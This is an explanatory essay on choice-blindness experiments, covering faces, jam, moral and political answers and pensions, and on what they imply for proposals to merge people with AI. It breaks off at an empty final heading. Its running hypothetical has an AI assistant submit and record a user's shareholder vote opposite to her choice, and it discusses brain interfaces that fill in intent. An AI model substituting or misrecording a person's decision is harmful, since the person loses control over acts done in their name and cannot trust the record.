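# Choice blindness and the illusion of having decided

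## How a decision can be swapped, and why it matters for merging with AI

Choice blindness is people's tendency to accept an outcome they did not choose as their own choice, without reporting the mismatch. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden named the effect in 2005, after an experiment in which they secretly gave participants the photograph they had just rejected, and many went on to explain why they liked it best. Related research concerns the sense of agency, which is the experience or judgement that one is causing an action and its effects. People can have this sense without having caused anything, or lack it for something they did themselves.

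The two literatures concern how well people can tell their own decisions from those that someone or something else made for them. The question was fairly academic when an experimenter with a trick card made the swap, but it has more practical importance now that software proposes, completes and carries out many ordinary choices, and several heads of technology companies want to join people to AI even more closely.

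### One vote, followed through its stages

Suppose a woman called Ruth uses an AI assistant to draft her replies to messages, choose her household purchases and cast the votes that come with her shares. A company she holds shares in asks its shareholders to approve a new pay plan for the chief executive. The assistant shows Ruth a summary and two buttons. She reads the summary, decides the plan is too generous and presses "against", but the assistant submits her vote as "for". Eight days later, her monthly digest records that she voted for the plan and includes an option to add a note of her reasons for her files.

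Ruth may write back that this is wrong. She may vaguely sense that something is off and let it go. Or she may sincerely reply that a company has to pay well to keep good people.

Ruth is fictional, but any decision that a person hands to an assistant passes through roughly the same stages as hers.

| Stage | In Ruth's case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown | A summary of the pay plan and two buttons | A slanted summary, a missing option |
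| Choice | She settles on "against" and presses the button | Pressure, a preselected answer |
| Record | The assistant stores her answer | The opposite answer goes into the file |
| Execution | The assistant submits the vote | The vote differs from the stored answer |
| Outcome | She sees a confirmation | The screen shows an answer she never gave |
| Stated reasons | She writes a note for her files | She explains a choice she did not make |

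Steering means influencing a person before or while they choose, so that they themselves pick what the influencer wants. Had the assistant opened its summary with the company's record profits and put the size of the award in a footnote, Ruth might have pressed "for" with her own finger. A swap comes later. It covertly replaces the chosen option, answer or record after the person has chosen. The result is a substituted decision: one that somebody records or carries out in Ruth's name and that differs from the one she made. (A software fault can produce a substituted decision too, with nobody hiding anything. From where Ruth sits, the two look the same.)

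The distinction matters for detecting interference. After steering, Ruth's button press, the stored answer, the vote and her memory all agree, so an auditor who compares them will find nothing. A swap leaves a discrepancy somewhere. If the stored answer is right and the submitted vote is wrong, comparing the two exposes the problem without Ruth's help. If only the confirmation is wrong, the company has counted the vote she wanted, and the harm is to her understanding of what she did. Her actual case is worse because the wrong answer was entered in the record, so the file, the vote and the digest all match. Unless a separate log of the button press survives, Ruth's memory is the only evidence of the swap.

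Psychologists distinguish two ways Ruth might object. A concurrent report is made during the trial, which for her means saying, when the digest arrives, that this was not her vote. A retrospective report is made only afterwards, when somebody asks. For example, a friend might ask in the autumn whether any of the year's votes looked odd, and Ruth might pick this one out. A retrospective report helps her less, because the company will have counted the vote months earlier. If she does neither and writes her note about keeping good people, she has confabulated, meaning she has given a sincere but false account of her reasons or her past.

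### Why anyone would explain a choice they did not make

Ruth's note is much less strange if people don't learn their reasons by looking inward. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people mostly don't. When asked why they acted as they did, people infer a plausible cause from what they and those around them believe about human behaviour, then report it as though they had observed it. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that there may be "little or no direct access to higher order cognitive processes".

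In the paper's best-remembered study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asked shoppers which was of the best quality. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when giving their reasons, and when the experimenters asked whether position might have affected them, nearly all said no.

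This is good evidence that people can miss a cause of their own behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they cannot observe their own thinking at all, because a shopper who judged the last pair best could have reported that judgement accurately without knowing what had biased it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a more general test, which was to compare participants' explanations with the predictions of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. If the participants were no more accurate than the outsiders, both groups had presumably drawn on the same common knowledge.

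Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, describe how this programme stalled. They counted 2,633 citations of the 1977 article by May 2006 but found no systematic research programme continuing its work. The comparison with outsiders had proved very hard to interpret, because a participant might look inward, find the true reason, and still score no better than an outsider who had guessed it. White, reviewing the debate in 1987, judged the original proposal untestable at the time, partly because nobody had defined where a mental process ends and its product begins. The medical cases didn't help much either. Patients with split brains or Korsakoff's syndrome (a memory disorder) sometimes give explanations that are obviously untrue, but Johansson and colleagues point out that for healthy people, researchers had no agreed example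 of a genuine report to compare with a suspect one.

A swap supplies the missing comparison. When an experimenter switches the only two options, they know which one the person wanted, and can compare how people explain choices they made with how they explain choices they didn't make. This gives much stronger evidence of confabulation than the stockings did, though some explanations remain ambiguous. "Nice eyes" may be true of both faces, so a reason is plainly a confabulation only if it fits the face the person didn't choose and not the one they did.

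It also changes what is in doubt. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people know *why* they choose, but they never claimed that shoppers lost track of *which* stockings they had picked. Ruth could be entirely wrong about what moved her to press "against" and still know that she pressed it. Something more has to fail before she is wrong about that too.

Vision research had already suggested that a swap might go unnoticed. Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change in a scene when something briefly interrupts the view. In an experiment that Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin published in 1998, a man stopped pedestrians to ask for directions. Two people then carried a door between him and the pedestrian, and a different man took his place behind it. About half of the pedestrians carried on giving directions to the new man. They arguably had no stake in who was asking, and one would expect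 people to be better at noticing a change to something they had just chosen for reasons. In *Choice Blindness*, the doctoral thesis that collects the first experiments on this question, Johansson (2006) started from change blindness and swapped things that people had just chosen. He remarked that most people who hear the set-up think they would have noticed.

### The proposal to merge

Ruth and her assistant are a modest example of a coupled person and AI, in which the AI routinely proposes, completes, records or carries out the person's choices through a screen or an implant. Some people in the technology industry think a far closer coupling is humans' best protection against machines more capable than they are.

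Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set out one version of the case for merging with AI in *The Merge* in 2017. He argued that superhuman AI will happen unless humanity destroys itself first, and that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He called merging "probably our best-case scenario" because it would make humans and AI "one team" whose members care about each other's well-being. This might involve electrodes in the brain, or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Altman thought the merge had already begun, with phones directing what people do and when, feeds determining how they feel, and search engines determining what they think. He was describing steering, in the terms used above, and he added that gradual processes are hard to notice.

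Elon Musk's version gives humans a more definite job, which is to supply the will. He launched Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016, and Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) described its stated mission as getting ahead of superhuman intelligence. He explained his reasoning in August 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Averaged over a day, he said, a person puts out less than one bit of information per second, while a computer could communicate at terabits per second. He compared a computer talking to a human to someone talking to a tree, and said it is hard to make a plant happy when it is "not saying a lot". If human output rose by three to six orders of magnitude, or possibly more, he argued, "we could better align collective human will with AI", though he did not consider this a panacea or a sure thing. In his account, older parts of the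 brain do the wanting, the cortex works out how to get what they want, and phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two.

Neither man has dropped the idea. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes a later post in which Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly". In January 2026 Merge Labs, a company he co-founded, announced $252 million in seed funding. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reported that the company plans to link brains to AI with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, on a schedule of "decades rather than years". Also that January, Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, noted Musk's promise to increase production of Neuralink's chips that year so that humans could keep pace with superintelligent systems. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which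 has no company to promote, doubts that humans can keep their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". The devices are still far behind these hopes. Neuralink's first patient gained the ability to move a cursor with his mind, according to the summary that introduces Vance's *The Merge*.

### The assumption underneath

If humans are to remain the source of will, the will that reaches the machine has to be theirs, and somebody has to be able to tell when it isn't. The proposals cover the first condition at length and the second very little. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents brain interfaces as a more direct way for people "to express intent", then adds that they will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Interpreting a noisy signal means filling in what is missing with what is likely. When the likely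 thing is not what the person meant, the interface substitutes a different decision after the person has chosen but before the choice is recorded, the same point at which Ruth's vote went wrong.

Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, gives the most detailed picture of what this might be like, and presents it as attractive. She left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, which trains models to turn non-invasive brain recordings into text. She imagines a morning in 2027 when she wears a headband and looks over some plots that a coding agent has made. The labels confuse her and a paragraph annoys her. Conduit's model turns these "vague thoughts" into finished instructions, using what it has learned about language and the kinds of things she might say. An auto-send setting passes the instructions to the agent every ten seconds. Later, while making coffee, she briefly thinks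 about a lunch the next day. The agent takes this as a prompt, judges that one of her plots needs updating before she shows it to anyone, and starts work.

It is hard to say when that morning she decided anything. Being annoyed by a paragraph is not the same as deciding to have it rewritten. She might well have decided that a second later, or she might have shrugged and read on. Once the new paragraph is on the screen, does she remember having asked for it?

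More bandwidth should make the decoder misread Ruth less often, because a richer signal leaves it less to fill in. But it would also let far more decisions through in an hour, and nobody has proposed a way for her to read them back that much faster. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk also agreed that AI might one day restore lost memories by constructing the most probable ones, though he called the idea esoteric. Ruth's memory was the only thing that contradicted the false record of her vote, so if the system that keeps the record also reconstructs her memory, she has no independent check left.

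A defender of merging could fairly reply that the person doesn't need to notice a swapped decision if the machine reliably shares their goals. Altman's "one team" can be read that way. But then all the safety comes from the shared goals, which someone has to secure by other means, whether or not the person has electrodes. In Musk's version, the human supplies the will, so we have to assume that the merged person could tell their own decisions from the machine's, at least often enough and on the matters that count.

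### What evidence would bear on it

Companies are most likely to publish the decoder's accuracy, which doesn't measure how often users catch its errors. Suppose Ruth's assistant handles 200 small decisions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong. That is an excellent record, but it still means 73 substituted decisions a year. About seven go through if she catches nine in ten of them, and about 55 if she catches one in four. How much this matters depends on whether they concern dishwasher tablets or votes, so a detection rate for trivial choices would not tell us much. The assumption could still hold if people miss swaps between strangers' faces, provided that they catch them where money, politics or health is at stake.

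What people do after missing a swap would also matter. If Ruth gets the same question the following spring and presses "against" again, she has kept her preference despite the false record, and asking her twice is a workable safeguard. If she now presses "for", she no longer holds her original preference, so it can't be used to check the record.

The assumption could still hold, depending on what produces the sense of agency. If the feeling of having decided comes from the brain's own preparation of the act, it might be missing when a machine acts first. If people instead infer afterwards that they decided, from how well the result fits what they had in mind, the feeling would be present whenever the machine's guess was plausible, and engineers train these systems to make plausible guesses.

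Most of the laboratory evidence could overstate or understate how often Ruth would miss a swap. Participants meet a swap only a handful of times, from a stranger they have no reason to distrust, whereas Ruth deals with her assistant every day. She may learn its habits and get better at catching its mistakes, or she may stop reading the digest by June. Experiments in which a machine supplies or alters the choice are closer to her situation and deserve more weight than any number of trick-card experiments.

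## The swap experiments, from faces to politics and money

The first swap experiment used photographs of women's faces. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues recruited 120 people, some of them students, and told them the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. An experimenter held up two photographs, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both pictures face down and slid the chosen one across the table for the participant to pick up. On some trials, the experimenter then asked the participant to explain the choice.

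Each participant went through 15 pairs. On the seventh, tenth and fourteenth, the experimenter hid a second card behind each visible photograph, showing the other face. As the experimenter put the pictures down, they pushed the hidden card forward and covered the visible one with a sleeve. The participant saw no face for about two seconds, then picked up the photograph of the woman they had just turned down. The experimenter asked them to explain their choice.

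The researchers also varied how easy the swaps should be to catch. One group had two seconds to look at each pair, another had five, and a third took as long as they liked. Within each group, some people got swaps between fairly similar faces, which independent raters had scored 5.7 out of 10 for similarity, and others got swaps between less similar faces, scored 3.4.

The researchers excluded two participants who saw through the trick at once because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 118 people and 354 swaps. Participants caught 46 of these at the time, or 13%, counting any sign of suspicion, including a remark that something had gone wrong with the choice. Unlimited viewing time helped, but even people who had it and were judging the less similar faces caught no more than 27%. Having five seconds instead of two made no difference. How similar the faces were made no difference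 either, which counts against the simplest explanation, that people mixed the two women up.

Afterwards an interviewer asked participants what they had thought of the experiment, whether anything about it had seemed odd, and whether they had noticed anything strange about the pictures. The interviewer asked those who still mentioned nothing whether they would notice if someone secretly switched the faces in a hypothetical experiment. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% thought they would. The interviewer then explained the trick, and anyone who now claimed to have suspected something could try to pick out the false photographs from their set. Counting all these late claims, even from people who also picked out genuine photographs, participants caught at most 26% of the swaps. If the interview had stopped after the question about whether anything had seemed odd, it would have produced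 only one retrospective report.

### Why later trials don't count

Even 13% is probably too high for people who suspect nothing, because someone who catches one swap starts looking for others. If ten people each meet three swaps and two of them catch all three, the detection rate is six in 30, or 20%. But those two people were already suspicious when they caught their second and third swaps. Johansson and colleagues therefore also calculated the rates without any trials that followed a person's first detection. In this example, that leaves two catches in 26 swaps, or about 8%.

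In one of the researchers' earlier computer experiments, which had 22 participants and five swaps each instead of three, the correction lowered the detection rate from 32% to 20%. The correction may make the rate too low, because it removes trials only from people who noticed something. If some people are more observant than others, the corrected figure gives too much weight to the unobservant ones. The true rate for an unsuspecting person probably lies between the corrected and uncorrected figures.

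The other computer experiments were small. Total detection rates were 19% for abstract patterns, with 20 participants, and 37% for men's faces, with 18. An eye-tracker in the experiment with men's faces confirmed that people looked at the pictures both while choosing and while explaining their choices, so they didn't miss the swaps by looking away.

Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them, so failing to report a swap doesn't mean that a participant had lost the information. Some may also have noticed and said nothing. The researchers deliberately measured what people volunteer when they have no reason to check, because everyday conversation rarely includes a test question. Ruth has roughly the same lack of reason to check when she reads her monthly digest.

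### What people said about faces they had rejected

Participants explained three swapped choices and three ordinary ones, so the researchers could compare the two sets of reasons. When explaining a choice they hadn't made, participants were not noticeably more likely to say less, laugh nervously or admit that they had no idea. Reports about swapped faces averaged 38 characters, and reports about chosen faces averaged 33. Three raters, who didn't know which reports followed a swap, scored them from 1 to 5 for emotionality, specificity and certainty, and found no difference. The average scores were slightly above the middle of each scale, so boredom doesn't explain the lack of difference. Participants did question their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of the reports.

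The researchers then checked which face each report described. Some reports were clear confabulations, mentioning features found only on the rejected face. In the paper's example, a person picks a blonde woman and then says they chose her because she had dark hair. Other reports could only be about the original choice, as when someone praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a different, solemn woman. These people had accepted the wrong photograph but may still have been giving their real reason. Vaguer reports could have been about either face.

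Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that the reasons people give for their actual choices are also confabulations, since they sound so much like the reasons people give for swapped ones. Johansson describes later comparisons of word frequencies and overall meaning that again found very few differences, and suggests that the burden of proof may fall on those who think people report their reasons truthfully.

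The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Thirty-three characters is about the length of "I liked her eyes and her big smile", and remarks that short can't differ much. The raters also couldn't search the ordinary reports for confabulation, because when someone is holding the face they chose, a true reason and an invented one both fit it. The experiment does show that a listener can't tell from the tone or detail of an explanation whether the speaker made the choice. If Ruth's friend read her note about keeping good people, he couldn't tell from its fluency how she had voted.

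### From jam to moral opinions

Few people care much which of two strangers they prefer, so the researchers tried choices that people make for themselves. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked shoppers at a supermarket tasting stall to choose between two jams and between two teas. The shoppers then sampled their favourite again and explained why they had preferred it. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic tricks with food and drink, explains that the experimenter swapped the jams by turning the two-ended pots upside down between tastings.

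Shoppers caught no more than a third of the swaps. They seem to have done better when the products were very different, but even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or the smells of mango and Pernod, they caught no more than half. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the researchers also found that better motivation made no difference to how many swaps shoppers caught. So the effect isn't limited to vision or to university laboratories. However, a shopper might reasonably conclude that they had misremembered the taste of a jam.

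Moral opinions ought to be harder to swap, because many people have formed theirs before the experiment. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and handed them a questionnaire on a clipboard. About half rated 12 general principles, and the rest rated 12 issues then in the Swedish news, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement).

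A slip printed with some of the statements was attached to the first page with weak glue. When the participant folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, exposing reversed versions of the same statements. The participant's marks stayed where they were, so someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked the participant to read the statement aloud, summed up the answer ("so you do agree that ...") and invited them to explain it. Each participant saw two reversed statements.

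Participants corrected 41% of the reversals on the spot. The figure rises to 47% when it includes those they later claimed to have noticed. 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. Those who objected said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and hardly anyone suspected the clipboard.

The explanations went further than they had with faces. Three raters, who didn't know the participants' original answers, read the transcripts and judged where each speaker stood. For 53% of participants, all three raters placed the person, at least once, on the opposite side from their original answer. By the raters' estimates, people also tended to argue more strongly when the false answer showed stronger agreement.

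Hall and colleagues doubt that these people had no real opinion to begin with, since that would mean about half of Swedes have no settled view on the most visible moral issues of the day. The average reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points on a nine-point scale, so the original answers were not clustered near the middle. Participants were more likely to correct answers they had felt strongly about, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when their original answer was at either extreme of the scale. People who said they had strong moral views in general did no better than anyone else.

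The false answers also came with good evidence, because participants saw a mark on the scale that they had made themselves only minutes earlier. Trusting such a mark over a hazy memory is usually sensible, and most of us would do the same with an old form or a bank statement. This makes the participants look less foolish, but it is bad news for Ruth, whose digest has the same kind of authority.

### Political answers before an election

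Late in Sweden's 2010 general election campaign, the Lund researchers tried the method on people in Malmö and Lund who intended to vote (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). They asked which coalition each person favoured, then how far they agreed with 12 statements on issues that divided left and right, such as raising gasoline taxes and letting private companies run major hospitals. While the participant marked their answers, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet that favoured the other side. The experimenter hid this sheet, which had adhesive on its back, under a notebook, then laid the notebook over the questionnaire so that the false answers stuck on top of the real ones.

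The experimenter altered some answers for 113 participants and left those of a 47-person control group unchanged. On average, they altered 6.8 answers for each of the 113, moving each answer by about a third of the length of the scale, and asked participants to explain four of them. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed. Just under half corrected none, and only one suspected that the researchers had interfered. Those who called themselves politically engaged, or certain of their views, were just as likely as others to miss the changes.

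The experimenter then laid a coloured template over the answers and added up the score with the participant. The total favoured the coalition the participant opposed, yet 92% of participants accepted it as their own. This is the most quoted number from the study, but it is less informative than the 22%. As Hall and colleagues point out, the adding took place in full view, so anyone who had accepted the individual answers had little choice but to accept the total.

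Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the study in Buenos Aires before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off. Three trained magicians conducted the interviews. The 56 participants caught 53 (40%) of the 131 altered answers they discussed, but 48 people missed at least one. Again, those who noticed blamed themselves, and nobody suspected a trick. None of the participants changed their vote, unlike some of the Swedes.

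The same researchers ran a much larger version online, which 3,106 people completed. The site showed each person four of their answers, one at a time, and asked how confident they were in each and whether they would like to change it. For most participants, the site had moved two of the four to the other side of the scale. Participants chose to change 45% of the 4,848 altered answers. They also changed about 7% of the unaltered answers, so some of the 45% must be second thoughts. But 33% of people with altered answers abandoned the survey before the end, compared with 27% of the control group, and some of the extra dropouts may have left because something looked wrong.

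Rieznik and colleagues had enough answers to compare which swaps people caught. Participants caught about a quarter of the swaps when they had only weakly agreed or disagreed with a statement, and the rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for the strongest opinions. Supporters of the government were better at catching swaps on social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while its opponents were better on corruption. Each side had built its case on those issues, so this is the best sign in these experiments that people notice more when they care more.

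The site moved strong opinions further than weak ones. It placed every altered answer just past the midpoint, at 40 or 60 on a 100-point scale, so an answer of 95 moved 55 points and an answer of 55 moved only 15. People may have noticed the size of the change rather than the threat to their convictions. In the Swedish election study, the corrected and uncorrected answers had moved by similar distances, which gives some support to the idea that conviction itself matters. In the street interviews by Rieznik and colleagues, detection averaged only about 40% even at the strongest end of the scale, which contradicts their conclusion that tricking people about their strongest views is almost impossible.

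People who asked for no change were also less confident in the altered answers, averaging 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for untouched answers of similar strength. Hall and colleagues had found no such drop in shoppers' confidence about jam or tea.

### Pensions, and the nearest thing to real money

A pension is the choice in these experiments that people would most regret getting wrong. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, recruited 100 people through advertisements on university campuses in Ireland, which was then preparing to enrol workers in pensions automatically. Two withdrew. The others each built up to five pension portfolios, choosing three to six funds for each from a fictional company's brochure and deciding what share of their contributions to put into each fund. They spent nearly five minutes on each portfolio on average, far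 longer than anyone spent choosing a face.

The experimenters took back the brochure and the answer sheet, and about five seconds later the portfolio appeared on a screen for the participant to explain. The experimenters had swapped one fund in the second portfolio for another of similar risk, and one in the fourth for a fund with a very different risk. They stopped as soon as a participant caught a swap, so the 24 people who caught the first never saw the second.

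Participants caught 24.5% of the swaps between similar funds. The 24 who did so left before the second swap, which was between dissimilar funds, and the rest caught 33.8% of those. If all 24 would have caught the second swap too, that figure rises to 50%, so McLaughlin and Somerville give the overall detection rate as a range, from 28.5% to 37.2%. A greater difference between the funds seems to have helped people notice the swap, as it may have done with jam, though the estimate depends on how many of the 24 would have caught the second one.

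People who took longer to choose, and those who scored better on a short test of financial knowledge, caught more swaps. People were less likely to catch a swap with each extra fund in the portfolio. Yet people who already had a pension were 25 percentage points less likely to catch a swap than those without one. McLaughlin and Somerville wonder whether people with pensions were less interested in the task. All of these results are tentative because the study had only 98 participants.

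Half of the participants read an introduction warning that automatic enrolment might let employers cheat their staff by changing their preferences without consent. When the experimenters then changed participants' preferences without consent, those who had read the warning caught no more of the changes than the others. The warning was only one sentence in a briefing sheet, but Ruth's situation is similar, because her contract with her assistant probably gives the risk no more space.

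Participants who missed a swap explained their choices very differently from those in the moral survey. McLaughlin and Somerville examined 115 explanations from trials in which the participant had not noticed the swap. In 62% of them, the participant described the fund they had originally chosen, although a different one was on the screen. Only 20% were clearly confabulated. In one of these, a participant who had picked a low-risk fund of American and European bonds praised the boom in Asia. The rest of the explanations were too vague to classify or missing.

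So most of the people who missed these swaps remembered roughly what they had wanted but failed to check it against the screen, rather than taking up a new preference. The difference in procedure probably explains much of this. A participant in the park read the reversed statement aloud and heard the experimenter repeat it, so they could not explain the answer without engaging with its new meaning. A pension investor saw one wrong name among about four, and many of the funds had easily confused names like "Prudence" and "Assurance". If Ruth had missed the word "for" in her digest and written that the plan was too generous, her note would have contradicted her recorded vote, and she would have resembled these investors.

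The main limitation, which McLaughlin and Somerville acknowledge, is that nobody's pension was at stake. Across the whole series, the subjects grow more serious, from faces to jam to politics to retirement, but no participant lost money or had a vote go to the wrong party. The voters in Malmö and Lund were discussing a survey. It is still unknown whether people would check more carefully if their savings were at risk, a question McLaughlin and Somerville call critical to the field.

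### Words and military decisions

In 2014, Andreas Lind and colleagues, also at Lund, changed the words people heard themselves say as they spoke. Participants named colours aloud while hearing themselves through headphones. At chosen moments, the headphones played an earlier recording of the participant's own voice saying a different word, timed to coincide with their speech. Some people accepted the inserted word as the one they had spoken. Johansson uses the term "voice blindness" for choice blindness about purely spoken decisions.

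Lind's group took the result to mean that speakers rely partly on hearing themselves to know what they have said. Meekings and colleagues disputed this, pointing to the role of attention. A person busy with an awkward task, with their own voice in their ears, may rely on the sound far more than they would in conversation. That seems a fair objection to the general theory of speech. It applies less to a device that speaks for someone, because the user would also be busy with something else and listening to the output.

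The most recent setting is the armed forces. *Choice Blindness in a Military Setting*, which *Human Factors* published online in April 2026, examines the effect in applied military contexts, where accepting someone else's decision as one's own could have much more serious consequences than it would in a choice of jam.

### Comparing the rates

| Domain | Sample | How the swap worked | Detection rate |
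|---|---|---|---|
| Women's faces | 118 people, 354 swaps | Hidden second card | 13% at the time, at most 26% by any measure |
| Jam and tea | Supermarket shoppers | Containers secretly switched before a second sample | No more than a third |
| Moral statements | 160 people, two reversals each | Glued slip that came away and reversed the wording | 41% at the time, 47% in all |
| Political answers, Sweden | 113 people | False answer sheet stuck over the real one | 22% of the altered answers discussed |
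| Political answers, Buenos Aires | 56 people, 131 swaps | Questionnaire exchanged by a magician | 40% |
| Political answers, website | 4,848 altered answers | Answer moved to the other side of the scale | 45%, against about 7% changes to untouched answers |
| Pension funds | 98 people, up to two swaps each | One fund replaced on a screen | 28.5% to 37.2% |

The figures in the last column don't establish that people know their moral views better than their pensions, or their pensions better than their taste in faces.

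They mostly count swaps, and counting people can give a very different impression. The Swedish voters caught 22% of the altered answers they discussed, but 53% of the voters caught at least one, because most had several chances. About half of the pension investors caught at least one swap. The rate per swap is the one to use for estimating how many of Ruth's decisions go wrong, but the rate per person, which is considerably more encouraging, matters more for whether she will ever find out that her assistant is unreliable.

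Objecting was also easier on the website, which invited people to change every answer it showed them. The experimenter with the photographs never asked whether this was the woman they had picked, so a participant who felt faintly uneasy would have had to interrupt a stranger instead of clicking a button. Johansson and colleagues included trials after a first detection in their 13%, whereas McLaughlin and Somerville ended the session once a participant detected a change.

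Even with faces alone, the rate depends heavily on the procedure. In *This is the person you selected* (2014), Sauerland and colleagues had people choose between faces and then justify their choices, some of which had been swapped. Only 27% of the swaps passed without an objection at the time, compared with 87% in the original experiment. This 60-percentage-point gap is wider than any gap between domains in the table.

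Trust also makes a difference. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues ran three experiments in which they gave participants hints about how competent the experimenter was. When the experimenter seemed less reliable, people were more likely to report that they had received the wrong item. Most of the experimenters in the table appeared competent, as would an assistant that got 999 out of 1,000 decisions right.

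The most awkward difference between these experiments and Ruth's case is timing. Nearly all the swaps took place within seconds or minutes of the choice, while Ruth's digest reaches her after eight days. Sauerland and colleagues also asked people to identify a face they had seen before, as an eyewitness would, and then showed them a different face as if they had picked it. Between 32% and 35% failed to object at the time when the swap came straight away, and 68% failed to when it came 48 hours later.

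## Failing to notice, or noticing and saying nothing

Most of the detection rates in these experiments are based on whether participants object. A participant who notices that she has picked up the wrong photograph but politely explains why she likes it is recorded as having missed the swap. Psychologists call noticing a swap without saying so at the time "covert detection". It matters a great deal for what we can learn about self-knowledge from these experiments, because a person who stays quiet may still know exactly what she decided.

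In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) divide a swap trial into two steps. The person first has to remember the choice and notice that the outcome doesn't match it. They then have to work out what caused the mismatch and decide whether to mention it. Ruth could fail at either step. She might have forgotten about the pay plan by the time the digest arrives, so nothing in it looks wrong. Or she might remember deciding against the plan, see the word "for", and say nothing because she supposes that she pressed the wrong button.

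### An early disagreement about silence

In a commentary on the 2006 article by Johansson and colleagues, James Moore and Patrick Haggard of University College London suggested that some participants might suspect a mismatch but be unwilling to admit it to the experimenter. They also thought that choosing a face was too unimportant to reveal much. When little is at stake, a participant holding the wrong photograph finds it easier to come up with new reasons that make her action look successful than to accept that it failed. Moore and Haggard proposed testing people on more important decisions, such as moral ones, and giving participants independent evidence that their actions would sometimes not turn out as intended. They added that even if people often invent their reasons for acting, people generally know that they acted.

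The Lund group replied that judging faces is a familiar kind of decision. It is no more artificial than the tasks in Haggard's own field, where people watch a revolving clock and report when they felt the urge to move a finger. The group also doubted that people had noticed the swaps and said nothing. It had by then tested close to 500 people, and many were "utterly surprised" to learn about the swaps. Most of those who had reported nothing had also predicted that they would notice a swap, and the group thought it would be "very odd" for people to say this if they had noticed one and kept quiet.

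This is good evidence that few participants had seen through the trick, but much weaker evidence that they hadn't noticed a mismatch. Someone who noticed a mismatch but thought she had pointed at the wrong picture would still be surprised to hear about the switch, and she could sincerely expect to catch one in future.

Researchers have since tried both of Moore and Haggard's proposals. The effect persisted in the moral survey, despite its more serious subject. Evidence that the experimenter makes mistakes led people to report more swaps, at least for a while.

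### Eight swaps and an eye-tracker

Grassi and colleagues designed two experiments to find the people who notice and stay quiet. The first had 41 participants. On each of 30 trials, the participant looked at two colour photographs for three seconds and chose the one they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. On 16 trials, they then rated the picture and their confidence in the choice. After looking at a cross on the screen for two and a half seconds, they saw one picture on its own for five seconds and explained why they had chosen it. On eight of the 16, the computer showed the picture they had rejected. An eye-tracker measured their pupils throughout, because pupils widen when people are surprised.

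At the end, participants answered an open question about whether they had noticed anything special. The researchers then told them about the swaps, asked those who had kept quiet why, and gave everyone a surprise memory test. Participants had to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30 pairs in a different order.

The second experiment was closer to the original work from Lund. Its 23 participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces, shown in black and white with neutral expressions. Eight of the 30 trials again included a swap.

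| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at once | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Picked out in the memory test | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Reported at once or picked out later | 92.1% | 71.7% |
| Share of unreported swaps picked out later | 83% (115 of 138) | 29% (20 of 68) |
| Unaltered trials wrongly picked out as swaps | 3.3% | 8.7% |

With photographs, people identified far more swaps afterwards than they objected to at the time. Only ten of the 41 participants objected to the first swap, but 31 picked it out later. Another ten never objected during the experiment, yet they later picked out an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps, as many as the other participants did.

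Their reasons for keeping quiet were ordinary. Among 13 people who had reported some swaps but not others, 11 said they had thought they pressed the wrong key, and seven had suspected an error in the computer or the experiment (they could give more than one reason). Of the ten who never objected, nine had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One of the ten was visibly startled by the first two swaps and made remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", but still gave reasons for the choice.

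Eight of the ten said they had explained why they chose the picture in front of them, although it was the wrong one. Their explanations are hard to call confabulations, because these people knew they had picked something else and seem to have been doing what they thought the task required. If Ruth's digest asks why she supports the pay plan, she might write about keeping good people because she believes that reason, or because there is a box to fill in.

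The pupil measurements were consistent with the memory test. Participants' pupils were wider when they saw a swapped picture than when they saw their own choice, including on swaps they didn't report. In the photograph experiment, a simple rule based on pupil size could tell swapped trials from unaltered ones with 65.5% accuracy. The same method did no better than chance at telling reported swaps from unreported ones.

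### How much this settles

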